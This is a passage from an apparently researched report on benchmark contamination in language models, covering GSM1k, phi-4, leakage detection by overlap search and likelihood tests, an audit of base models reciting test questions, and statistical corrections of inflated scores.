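The same arithmetic applies to the models without a gap. GPT-4o solves about 93% of new problems, so memorising one problem in eight would raise its score by less than a point, too little for GSM1k to detect. If a strong model has a gap near zero, its score is hardly inflated, but its training data may still have contained test problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. They think it unlikely that Mistral took special care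 with the data for its largest model only.

### Why the gaps exist

To see whether memorised test problems caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log probability per character that each model gave to the text of GSM8K's test set, which should be higher if the model has trained on it. Across models, this measure and the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Zhang and colleagues call the same number r² in their abstract, which would imply a stronger relationship.

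This suggests that partial memorisation played some part, but there were large exceptions. Of all the models, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B gave the test set the lowest probability and the instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their gaps were nearly the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, 7.2 points, although it gave the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that rewarded correct steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rewards passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.

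The Llemma models, which specialise in mathematics, are an example of leakage with no visible effect. Their developers published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it. The models assigned the test text a high probability, but there was almost no gap between their scores on GSM8K and on the newly written problems.

A gap can also arise without any leak. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark or release whichever checkpoint scores best on it. Picking the best of many checkpoints favours those that scored well partly by chance, and that advantage does not carry over to new problems. GSM1k therefore measures how far a GSM8K score overstates performance on equivalent problems, whatever the cause.

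The GSM1k result cannot settle the objection about the choice of topics, because GSM1k's problems are deliberately of the same kind as GSM8K's. A model trained on thousands of school word problems has an equal advantage on both tests, so that training does not show up in the gap between its scores. The result also does not extend to phi-1.5's scores on common sense or to phi-1's scores on HumanEval, for which the only newly written test was the small one by Gunasekar and colleagues.

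Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 387*, describes GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from Apple that makes small changes to GSM8K problems. Its results suggested that most models were overfitted to the originals, though the changes affected larger models less. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the numbers in an old problem covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has memorised the method for the original can still solve such a variant, so a newly written test exposes this kind of leak better.

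### How phi-4 handled the issue

In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) say that they improved the removal of test questions for phi-4, Microsoft's next major release, which has 14 billion parameters. They acknowledge that standard filters miss rephrased questions, which leaves some uncertainty about how well the model generalises. The risk of leaked questions was considerable, since they had collected tens of millions of problems and solutions from public websites and other sources. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens, and the model was trained on it almost 14 times.

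"Phi-4 Technical Report" uses the AMC-10 and AMC-12 competitions of November 2024 as a check, because they took place after phi-4's developers had collected all the training data. The developers ran the model on these problems only after fixing its training settings, so they could not have tuned it to them. Averaged across 100 runs on each of the four tests, phi-4 scored higher than models of similar size and several much larger ones.

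Leaked answers cannot explain that result, and it makes phi-4's 80.4% on MATH more believable, because both tests use competition problems. It does not show how much the MATH score is inflated, since nobody matched the AMC problems to MATH's in difficulty. Like GSM1k, it also does not show how much of the model's performance comes from heavy training on problems of the same type.

Microsoft's team wrote the questions for PhiBench, its private test, and made sure that none were in the pretraining data. phi-4 scored 56.2, behind GPT-4o-mini at 58.7, Llama-3.3-70B at 57.1 and GPT-4o at 72.4, although it had beaten all three on MATH. PhiBench also covers other skills, such as debugging code and finding errors in proofs, so the difference may not be due to leakage. The team used PhiBench to choose data and training settings, which if anything should have raised phi-4's score.

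Other phi-4 results support the view that synthetic data makes a model good at what its designers choose to cover. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. phi-4 itself was poor at following detailed instructions, scoring 63.0 on a test of this skill, compared with 78.7 for the similar-sized Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers attribute this partly to their synthetic data, which they designed around questions and reasoning.

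Developers are still working on synthetic textbooks, and the evidence for small gains is still hard to judge. *Beyond Rephrasing* found that its method helped in two model settings, but it trained each condition only once, so it could not measure how much scores vary between runs.

New questions also stay new only for a while. Yang and colleagues recommend one-time questions, such as those from weekly programming contests. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They also held back a few extra problems in case the test leaked when they sent it to companies that run their models only on their own servers.

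## Finding leakage in released models and correcting their scores

GSM1k, the set of newly written school problems, estimates a clean score directly, but people had to write and check every question. Less laborious methods look for traces of the test in the training data, in the probabilities a model assigns to text, or in the text it writes. All of them miss some leaks, and working out what the model would have scored without a leak is harder than finding the leak.

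### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test questions, then check whether the model did better on the questions they found. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HRM-Text* for a 1-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch for about $1,500. It scored 82.2% on DROP, a reading comprehension test that often requires counting or arithmetic, while Olmo 3 7B scored 71.5%.

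They looked for runs of 13 consecutive tokens that a test question shared with the training data, and calculated the share of the question's tokens that lay in such runs. They called questions with a share below 20% "clean" and those with at least 80% "dirty", and also formed the opposite groups, "not clean" and "not dirty". For each group, they compared the average score with the scores of random groups of the same size:

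Z = (group's average − expected average of a random group) / standard deviation of random groups' averages

They counted leakage as a significant help only if Z was more than 2 away from zero in all four groups. Of the benchmarks compared, only DROP met this threshold.

| Group of DROP questions | Number | Average share matched (%) | Score (%) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5,904 | 0.0 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
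| Not clean | 3,632 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Not dirty | 6,576 | 6.1 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| Dirty | 2,960 | 97.5 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

When the researchers required runs of 20 tokens instead of 13, the effect on DROP was no longer significant. A longer run is harder to match, so some questions that counted as dirty at 13 tokens may have counted as clean at 20. Neither length is the correct one, and a developer who reported only the second result would have reported no significant effect of leakage on DROP.

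Leakage probably inflated the score only slightly. The average over all questions was 82.3%, so if the clean questions are as hard as the others, leakage added about 1.2 points. But the others may have scored higher because they are easier. The search also didn't look for answers. Many DROP questions share a passage, so some matches may come from a passage that appeared in the training data with other questions.

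An inflation of 1.2 points cannot explain a lead of almost 11 points over Olmo 3 7B. Training on the test task might explain more of it. HRM-Text was trained only on pairs of instructions and responses, many from FLAN, a collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Wang and colleagues trained a standard model of the same size on the same kind of data with the same objective, and it also beat Olmo on DROP, scoring 75.3%. An overlap search cannot detect training on the test task, because the data need not contain any of the test questions.

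Outsiders can run such searches only on published training data. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public website, lists contamination rates for several open corpora and lets anyone submit new benchmarks to be checked. Like the filters described earlier, a search for exact wording misses reworded questions.

### Testing a model's probabilities

If the training data is secret, evaluators can still check whether a model predicts the test text suspiciously well. Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them, so evaluators need something to compare the test with.

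*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) calculates the log probability a model gives each multiple-choice question with its options in every possible order, which means 24 orders for four options. If one order is far more probable than the rest, the model has probably trained on the question in that order. This works even when a developer has shuffled the options to hide a leak. If nobody has shuffled them, checking whether the original order is the most probable is enough.

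If all orders of the answer options are equally natural, a model that has never seen the test should rank the original order highest for about one question in 24, or 4.2%. But test writers tend to list numbers in ascending order and put "none of the above" last, so such a model may favour the original order more often.

Other tests score the text as a whole. The simplest uses the average log probability of the text's tokens, which is the loss with the sign reversed. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, since unfamiliar text usually contains some surprising words and memorised text doesn't. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how varied the model's predictions were at each position. The zlib method divides the loss by the text's compressed size, so that repetitive text doesn't look memorised just because it is easy to predict.

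In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei and colleagues measured how well these tests work on the Hubble models. Each "perturbed" Hubble model, trained on data with test questions inserted, has a "standard" twin trained the same way without them, whose score directly measures the clean score. They used the pair with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The inserted questions came from MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, and Hubble's developers had assigned each question at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

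The table shows how often a test gave a leaked question a higher score than a clean one, in percent. Guessing would give 50%.

| Copies of the leaked question | MMLU, loss | MMLU, Min-K%++ | WinoGrande, loss | PopQA, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| 16 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
| 64 or 256 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |

The tests are almost perfect at 64 copies or more and nearly useless at one. A better formula is unlikely to help much with single copies. Wei and colleagues also compared each question's probability under the perturbed and standard models, which no outsider could do for an ordinary model, but this reached only 52.9% on MMLU.

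In Sela's experiment, the loss identified GSM8K problems that the models had seen only once, but those models had trained on the leaked problems just before the test. In Hubble, the single copy was somewhere among 500 billion tokens, and most of the later text was unrelated to it.

### Four base models that recite tests

The most convincing evidence of a leak is a model that writes out test questions that were not in its prompt. Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of a problem, so the models could have guessed some of the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, describes a stricter method. The researchers gave a base model a few worked examples and one test question, as in a normal evaluation, but disabled the settings that end the output after the answer. They then compared what the model wrote next with the other test questions, excluding any in the prompt.

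They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or its passage, and the correct answer in one item. For HumanEval, it had to reproduce the complete reference program, and a different working program did not count. The comparison ignored capitalization and spacing but allowed no paraphrases. For GSM8K, the question and the final number were enough.

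The researchers applied this method to 20 benchmarks and four recent base models from Chinese companies: ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from Baidu, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base from DeepSeek, Hy3-preview-Base from Tencent and MiMo-V2.5-Base from Xiaomi. In all four, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, called the active parameters. The parameter counts in the table come from 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), a Chinese technology report on ERNIE's release. The next three columns give the percentage of each test that the model recited, and the last two give its average score over the 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every recited question wrong. They call the adjusted average the Anti-Hack score.

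| Model | Parameters, total / active (billions) | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Reported average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 280 / 14 | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 310 / 15 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 295 / 21 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 / 13 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 77.95 | 76.48 |

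ERNIE fell from first place to last. It also reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the other three models reproduced none of it. MiMo lost points mostly in programming, where its HumanEval score dropped from 98.78% to 25.76%.

These models are all of similar size, and none is small. The audit therefore shows a leak changing their ranking, but it does not show whether a leak can lift a small model above much larger ones.

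ERNIE almost certainly trained on the tests. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense, it wrote out the next 15 questions in order, and 14 of them matched the test exactly. It also reproduced GSM8K problems with their worked solutions. Both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a HumanEval problem about counting fruit, including the original's misspelling "examble". A model would not learn the order of the questions from scattered quotations on the web, so ERNIE's training data probably contained whole test files.

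The audit cannot show how often or when ERNIE trained on the tests. According to Baidu's announcement, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), pretraining covered 33.5 trillion tokens. Training on that much other text would probably have erased the effect of a few early copies, so the tests likely appeared many times or late in the run. Baidu also says it released the model before any further training, which would place the leak in pretraining.

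In its announcement, dated 5 November, before the audit, Baidu described the model as "a clean research baseline", meaning a single checkpoint that makes training methods easy to compare. The leak undermines that use because researchers who start from a model that has memorized a benchmark can mistake recall for the effect of their own training method, as the dispute over random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math showed. Baidu does not appear to have replied to the audit in the press by early December 2026.

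### Matches that are not leaks

One of the 20 benchmarks, WinoGrande, produced false positives. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, although two of them reproduced very little of most other tests. This happened because WinoGrande's questions come in nearly identical pairs. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must decide who gets the easier cases in one question and who gets the harder cases in the other. A model given the first question in its prompt can write the second without having seen it. The worked examples in the prompt included such a pair, which would make the model more likely to continue in the same way.

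The researchers warn readers not to treat these matches as leaks, but still count them as wrong answers in their Anti-Hack average. WinoGrande alone accounts for about half a point of each model's loss. That is a small part of ERNIE's 16.6-point loss, but more than a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss and of Hy3's 1.3-point loss.

DROP may have a similar problem. The four models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of it, and many of its questions are about the same few passages on American football. A model that repeats the passage from its prompt and generates a question about who scored the first touchdown could match a real test question by chance.

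### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The same researchers looked for recall of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained model. In this benchmark, an agent carries out tasks on a computer, and tests hidden from the agent check the result. On 9 of 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated a rule while working that was in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1 of 63. When the researchers had the models list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. An automatic judge did the counting. A model can sometimes guess a rule. For a task in four-part harmony, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, but it may have guessed them, since ranges of this kind are standard in harmony textbooks. The difference between the two models is therefore better evidence of recall than any single rule.

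### Why the Anti-Hack score is not the clean score

Marking every recited question wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them. If it recites a share f of the test and has an accuracy of a on the rest, then

Anti-Hack score = (1 − f) × a

ERNIE's Anti-Hack score was 17.2%, and it could not have been higher than 19.9%, however good the model was at arithmetic, because ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K. The other three models recited few of the same problems and scored between 72% and 85%, so ERNIE would very likely have scored above 17% without the leak.

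Dividing the Anti-Hack score by 1 − f gives ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not recite. The table shows this accuracy for four benchmarks, with all figures in percent. The last column gives the range of the other three models' reported scores.

| Benchmark | Recited | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on the rest | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
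| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 88.4–95.8 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 71.7–85.3 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76.1 | 50.2 | 47.5–50.9 |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 86.9 | 80.6 | 92.3 | 86.5 | 81.1–84.7 |

The evidence of inflation is clearest on GPQA, where ERNIE answered 76.1% of the recited questions correctly but only 50.2% of the rest, which is about what the other models scored on the whole test. If the two groups are equally hard, the leak added about 9 points and accounts for all of ERNIE's lead. The same calculation gives an inflation of about 5 points on GSM8K and almost none on MMLU. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved all six of the problems it had not recited, but six out of 164 are too few for the calculation.

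These estimates are probably too high, because ERNIE may have trained on questions that it did not recite. If its training data contained the GSM8K file, the data most likely also included the problems that ERNIE did not reproduce. Its clean score on GSM8K is therefore probably below 86.5%, but nothing in the audit suggests that it is close to 17.2%.

HumanEval+ shows how much the strict matching rule can miss. It uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but many of its reference programs differ. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems but the exact reference program for only 6.1%. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 78.66% on HumanEval+ and 3.66% on HumanEval.

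The researchers also tried a looser rule, which counted a question as leaked if the model reproduced its text, even without the options and the answer. Under this rule, ERNIE's average fell further, to 60.93. MiMo's fell to 71.06, Hy3's to 76.41 and DeepSeek's to 74.45. ERNIE came last under every rule they tried. But the looser rule also counts more accidental matches as leaks, especially on tests with short or formulaic questions.

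The output limit also differed, at 256 tokens for MMLU and 4,096 for GPQA. The models therefore had far less room to recite MMLU questions, which may partly explain the low figure for MMLU. The researchers say that finding no matches does not establish that the training data was clean, and a model can gain from a leak that it cannot recite.

ERNIE came last, but it had the highest score of the four models on HellaSwag, PIQA and MATH-500, where the strict rule found no leaked questions for any model. On MATH-500, it scored 74.6% to Hy3's 69.2%. Its last place therefore doesn't show that it is the weakest model, although undetected leaks could have raised its scores on these benchmarks too. The audit does show that ERNIE's reported average is unreliable. Baidu's claim to the best results for a model of this size rests on the same kind of benchmarks, so it is unreliable too.

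### Inserting known questions on purpose

To do better than marking leaked questions wrong, evaluators need to estimate how likely it is that the model memorised each question and how likely it would have been to answer correctly without memorising it. Wei and colleagues propose that developers make the first estimate possible by "spiking" the training data, which means inserting some randomly chosen test questions a known number of times and keeping others out. Because the developer knows which of these questions the model saw, they can learn after training how to recognise a memorised question in that particular model.

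The second step is to turn a likelihood test into a probability. A Min-K%++ score of some value means little by itself, because its scale depends on the model. Wei and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the spiked questions, a technique called Platt scaling:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × s + B)))

Here s is the likelihood score of a question, c is the estimated probability that it leaked, and A and B are chosen to fit the curve to the questions whose leak status is known. The developer can then calculate c for every other question in the test.

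The other estimate, q, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. To estimate it, Wei and colleagues mostly used a different language model's confidence in the correct answer as a measure of how easy the question is, and fitted a second curve to questions that had not leaked. One weakness, which they do not discuss, is that the other model may have trained on the same public benchmark, in which case its confidence partly reflects its own leak.

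With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score can take several forms:

- The naive estimate is the ordinary score, the average of y.
- Reweighting counts each question in proportion to 1 − c, the probability that it is clean: Σ(1 − c)y / Σ(1 − c).
- Imputation ignores the model's answers and averages q.
- The combined estimate averages c × q + (1 − c) × y, so it trusts the model's answer where the question is probably clean and the prediction where it probably leaked.

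An invented test with three questions shows how they differ.

| Question | Answer (y) | Probability of a leak (c) | Chance of a correct answer without it (q) | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct (1) | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.99 |
| B | correct (1) | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.90 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.37 |
| C | wrong (0) | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.04 |

The ordinary score is two out of three, or 66.7%. The combined estimate is (0.99 + 0.37 + 0.04) / 3 = 46.7%. Most of the difference comes from question B, which the model answered correctly, but probably from memory. Reweighting gives (0.95 + 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.90) = 53.8%, and imputation gives 50%.

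The Anti-Hack score is a special case of the combined estimate, with c set to 1 for recited questions and 0 for all others. It is so harsh because it also sets q to 0 throughout.

### When the leaked questions are harder than the rest

Dropping the leaked questions corrects a model's score if those questions are a random sample of the test. Reweighting is a more gradual form of the same correction. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which a model would get 80% right without a leak, and 50 hard ones, of which it would get 20% right. Its clean score is 50%. Now suppose 30 questions leak, the model answers all of them correctly, and a perfect detector finds every one.

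| Leaked questions | Reported score (%) | Score after dropping them (%) | Clean score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 easy and 15 hard | 65.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 30 hard | 74.0 | 62.9 | 50.0 |
| 30 easy | 56.0 | 37.1 | 50.0 |

If the hard questions leaked, dropping them leaves 50 easy questions and only 20 hard ones, so the remaining test is too easy and the score stays too high. If the easy ones leaked, the remaining test is too hard, and the "corrected" score is further from the truth than the reported one. Better detection wouldn't help in either case, because the detector was already perfect. The correction also needs an estimate of how the model would have done on the dropped questions without the leak. With a q of 0.2 for each leaked hard question, the combined estimate is (40 + 4 + 6) / 100 = 50%, which matches the true score.

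Some evidence suggests that real leaks aren't random with respect to difficulty. In Olmo 3's data, for example, easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate. The GPQA calculation for ERNIE could be wrong for the same reason, since questions that are easy to recite may also be easy to answer.

### How well the corrections work

Wei and colleagues tried the estimates on the Hubble pair. They set aside half of the test questions, about 4,000, for calibration. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions from the rest, with 30% of the questions leaked, and compared each corrected score with the standard model's actual score on the same questions. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points (the root mean square over 1,000 draws). The leaked questions are a random sample in the first three columns of numbers. In the last three, they come from the easy,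 medium or hard questions that had 64 or 256 copies.

| Estimate | Random, 1 copy | Random, 16 copies | Random, 64 or 256 copies | Easy leaked | Medium leaked | Hard leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (no correction) | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Dropping above a threshold | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Reweighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
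| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

An older method, which needs no spiking, drops every question whose likelihood score is above a threshold. It chooses the threshold that makes the leak's apparent effect as large as possible. This works for heavy leaks, but when each leaked question occurred only once, it raised the error from 1.8 points to 7.4 because it kept dropping questions when there was almost nothing to find.

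For heavy random leaks, the combined estimate cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. Reweighting still had an error of 6.4 points, even though Min-K%++ had ranked every leaked question above every clean one. A perfect ranking doesn't guarantee correct probabilities, and here the calibration questions included many with only one copy, which look just like clean ones. This presumably made the fitted curve give questions with hundreds of copies too low a probability of being leaked.

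When the training data contained only one copy of the test set, none of the corrections was clearly better than leaving the score uncorrected. The likelihood tests can hardly detect a single copy, but it also hardly raises the score of a model trained on this much text, so not correcting for it does little harm.

The columns for non-random leaks follow the pattern of the invented test. When easy questions leaked, the ordinary score was off by only half a point, and every correction made it worse. When hard questions leaked, it was off by 29.2 points. Reweighting removed less than a quarter of that error. Imputation removed almost two-thirds but was still off by more than 10 points. Clean results on hard questions are difficult to predict. One predictor, a small language model called RoBERTa fine-tuned for the purpose, was off by 22 points when predicting the evaluated model's accuracy on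 hard MMLU questions, although its average error over the whole test was close to zero.

A developer would not know which column applies. The combined estimate is the safest choice for random leaks of unknown strength, but a corrected score can be trusted to within a point or two only when there is reason to think the leak was unrelated to question difficulty.

### What a developer would have to do

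Calibrating the likelihood test for reweighting took only about 10 spiked questions, provided that they covered a range of copy counts, because there were only two numbers to fit. Imputation, which predicts the clean result, needed several hundred to do as well.

The inserted texts need not come from the benchmark. Wei and colleagues calibrated a likelihood test on Wikipedia passages that had occurred a known number of times and then applied it to leaked benchmarks. For heavy random leaks, reweighting with this test reduced the error from 13.1 to 5.5 points on MMLU, from 4.6 to 1.4 on WinoGrande and from 24.0 to 5.8 on PopQA. Calibrating on MMLU itself lowered the MMLU error only slightly more, to 4.7 points. At 16 copies, however, calibrating on Wikipedia did not help on MMLU, where the error was 6.9 points with the correction and 6.4 without it. If the leaks are heavy, a developer could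 use such passages to correct scores on benchmarks that did not exist when the model was trained.

All the leaks in this simulation were exact copies. A model trained on paraphrases or translations might assign the original wording a fairly ordinary probability, and the correction would then leave most of the inflation in place. Wei and colleagues suggest training more pairs of models to test this.

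The method also ignores any effect a leak may have on questions that did not leak. The simulation could not show this effect because it used the standard model's answers for those questions. Wei and colleagues regard gains on unleaked questions as part of generalisation and see no need to remove them. On that view, the 20 points that Olmo 3 gained on the unseen half of the MuSR murder mysteries would remain in its corrected score.

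Spiking has to happen before or during training, so only developers can do it. It is too late to spike ERNIE, but Baidu could still calibrate the test if it kept a record of how many times particular texts appeared in the training data. Some developers already insert texts a known number of times for other reasons. Wei and colleagues point to Apertus, an open multilingual model whose makers added marked passages to study what it memorises, partly because of European rules. If developers published such passages with their copy counts, outsiders with access to the model's probabilities could do the calibration themselves.

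## Comparing models of different sizes and families

Leakage can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a small model would score 50% without leakage and a large one 65%. If 40% of the test leaks to the small model alone, and it gets 95% of the leaked questions right, its score becomes 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 95 = 68%, 3 points above the large model's. The small model would rank higher whenever more than a third of the test leaked to it.

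If the same questions leak to both models and both get 95% of them right, they report 68% and 77%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. When the leaked share f is the same for both models, the formula for a single score gives

reported gap = (1 − f) × gap in clean scores + f × gap in accuracy on leaked questions

The first term always shrinks, but the second can more than make up for it if the large model recalls more.

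| Leak | Small model (%) | Large model (%) | Large model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| 40% to the small model only, 95% accuracy on it | 68 | 65 | −3 |
| 40% to both, 95% accuracy for both | 68 | 77 | 9 |
| 40% to both, 60% accuracy for the small model and 90% for the large one | 54 | 75 | 21 |

The last case is realistic when there are few copies, since larger models retained more from each copy in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues. Released models show the same tendency. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) finds signs that leakage helped on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, and helped the 70-billion-parameter model more than the 7-billion one. The effect on MMLU as a whole was small, with the larger model scoring only 0.9 points lower on clean questions than on random samples of the test. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the share of outputs that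 exactly reproduced short English passages from the training data rose from 0.26% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.60% at 70 billion and 1.13% at 405 billion.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the training data of seven Llama 1 and Pythia models for questions from 13 benchmarks. They measured the effect of leakage as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean questions. Larger models gained more from leakage where they still had room to improve. The sizes of these gains are less certain, because the researchers preferred search methods that found a larger gain, which may partly be separating easy questions from hard ones.

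Models in the same family usually train on much the same text, so a leak distorts comparisons between them mainly because some models recall more of the leaked text than others. Models from different families can also differ in what leaked into their training text, as did the four Chinese base models whose ranking changed when researchers marked them wrong on questions they had recited. Families also differ in how well their training prepares them for a test they have never seen.

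### Preparing for a test without seeing it

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training. Some of these uses are open and direct. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of its Qwen 1.5 models, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by training trial models and comparing their benchmark scores. All of these methods can raise benchmark scores even if no test questions enter the training data.

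These practices are hard to call misconduct. People want models that answer questions, and predicting the next word of a web page is poor preparation for that, so developers have good reason to make training more like the task. A rule against doing so would also be impossible to enforce, since outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

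Developers train their models on different amounts of test-like material, which makes rankings less reliable. A test score then reflects both a model's ability and how much of this material it was trained on, so two models with the same underlying ability can score far apart. The Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little test-like material, all scored around chance on MMLU, so the larger ones looked no better than the small ones. Qwen 1.5 looked better than both Pythia and Llama 2 at every amount of training compute.

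### Giving every model the same preparation

The remedy that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose is to do more of the same thing. Before comparing models, the evaluator fine-tunes each of them on the same task data, enough of it that further practice would make little difference. For their 56 base models, which had 70 million to 70 billion parameters, they estimated pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted

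accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy expected from guessing, C is compute, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. The fine-tuning cut θ from 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K to about half a point on each.

To check the method, the researchers deliberately created a gap by fine-tuning a copy of each of the larger old models on the task data for one pass. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the real lead of newer models. When the researchers then gave both groups the full fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test. To test whether their settings had favoured the older models, they also chose the best of five learning rates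 for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. There was still no significant difference on MMLU.

After the adjustment, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed much the same trend, and none looked superior. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16. The apparent rise since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its size on MMLU and about a fifth on GSM8K.

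The adjustment also matters for tests that are unlikely to have leaked. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, revised its leaderboard in 2024, it chose GPQA and MuSR partly because it considered current models uncontaminated on them. The newer models still led by 1.4 and 1.5 points on these tests, and the lead disappeared after fine-tuning. Replacing a leaked test with a new one therefore doesn't remove the advantage of having trained on similar tasks.

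Giving all the models the same fine-tuning did not eliminate the newer models' lead on every benchmark. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, their lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest MATH problems it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, so the models had little practice with the letters E to J. When MMLU Pro was cut to four options, the lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. This remaining lead may reflect real progress, or fine-tuning questions that still didn't match the test.

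### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent when models below a certain scale do no better than guessing and larger ones improve sharply. Emergence makes it difficult to predict what a larger model will do from the results of smaller ones. On MMLU, the older models in the study began to beat guessing at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining, roughly the compute of Pythia-6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, that point fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia-410M. On GSM8K, it fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ after fine-tuning on 320,000 problems.

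After the fine-tuning, MMLU accuracy also rose steadily with compute instead of jumping. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before the fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. Much of the jump probably came from models learning to use lettered options, while their knowledge had been growing all along. Scoring the full answer texts, which doesn't require that skill, also gives a smoother curve.

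Other researchers had attributed emergence to the use of accuracy as the measure, because accuracy gives a model no credit for moving closer to the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Performance on MMLU still improved sharply at the same scale, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

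*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses the same shift to forecast when an ability will emerge. Its method fine-tunes small models and tracks where the ability appears. It could predict the point of emergence with up to four times less compute than an untuned model would need to reach it. It is unclear why this works. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused.

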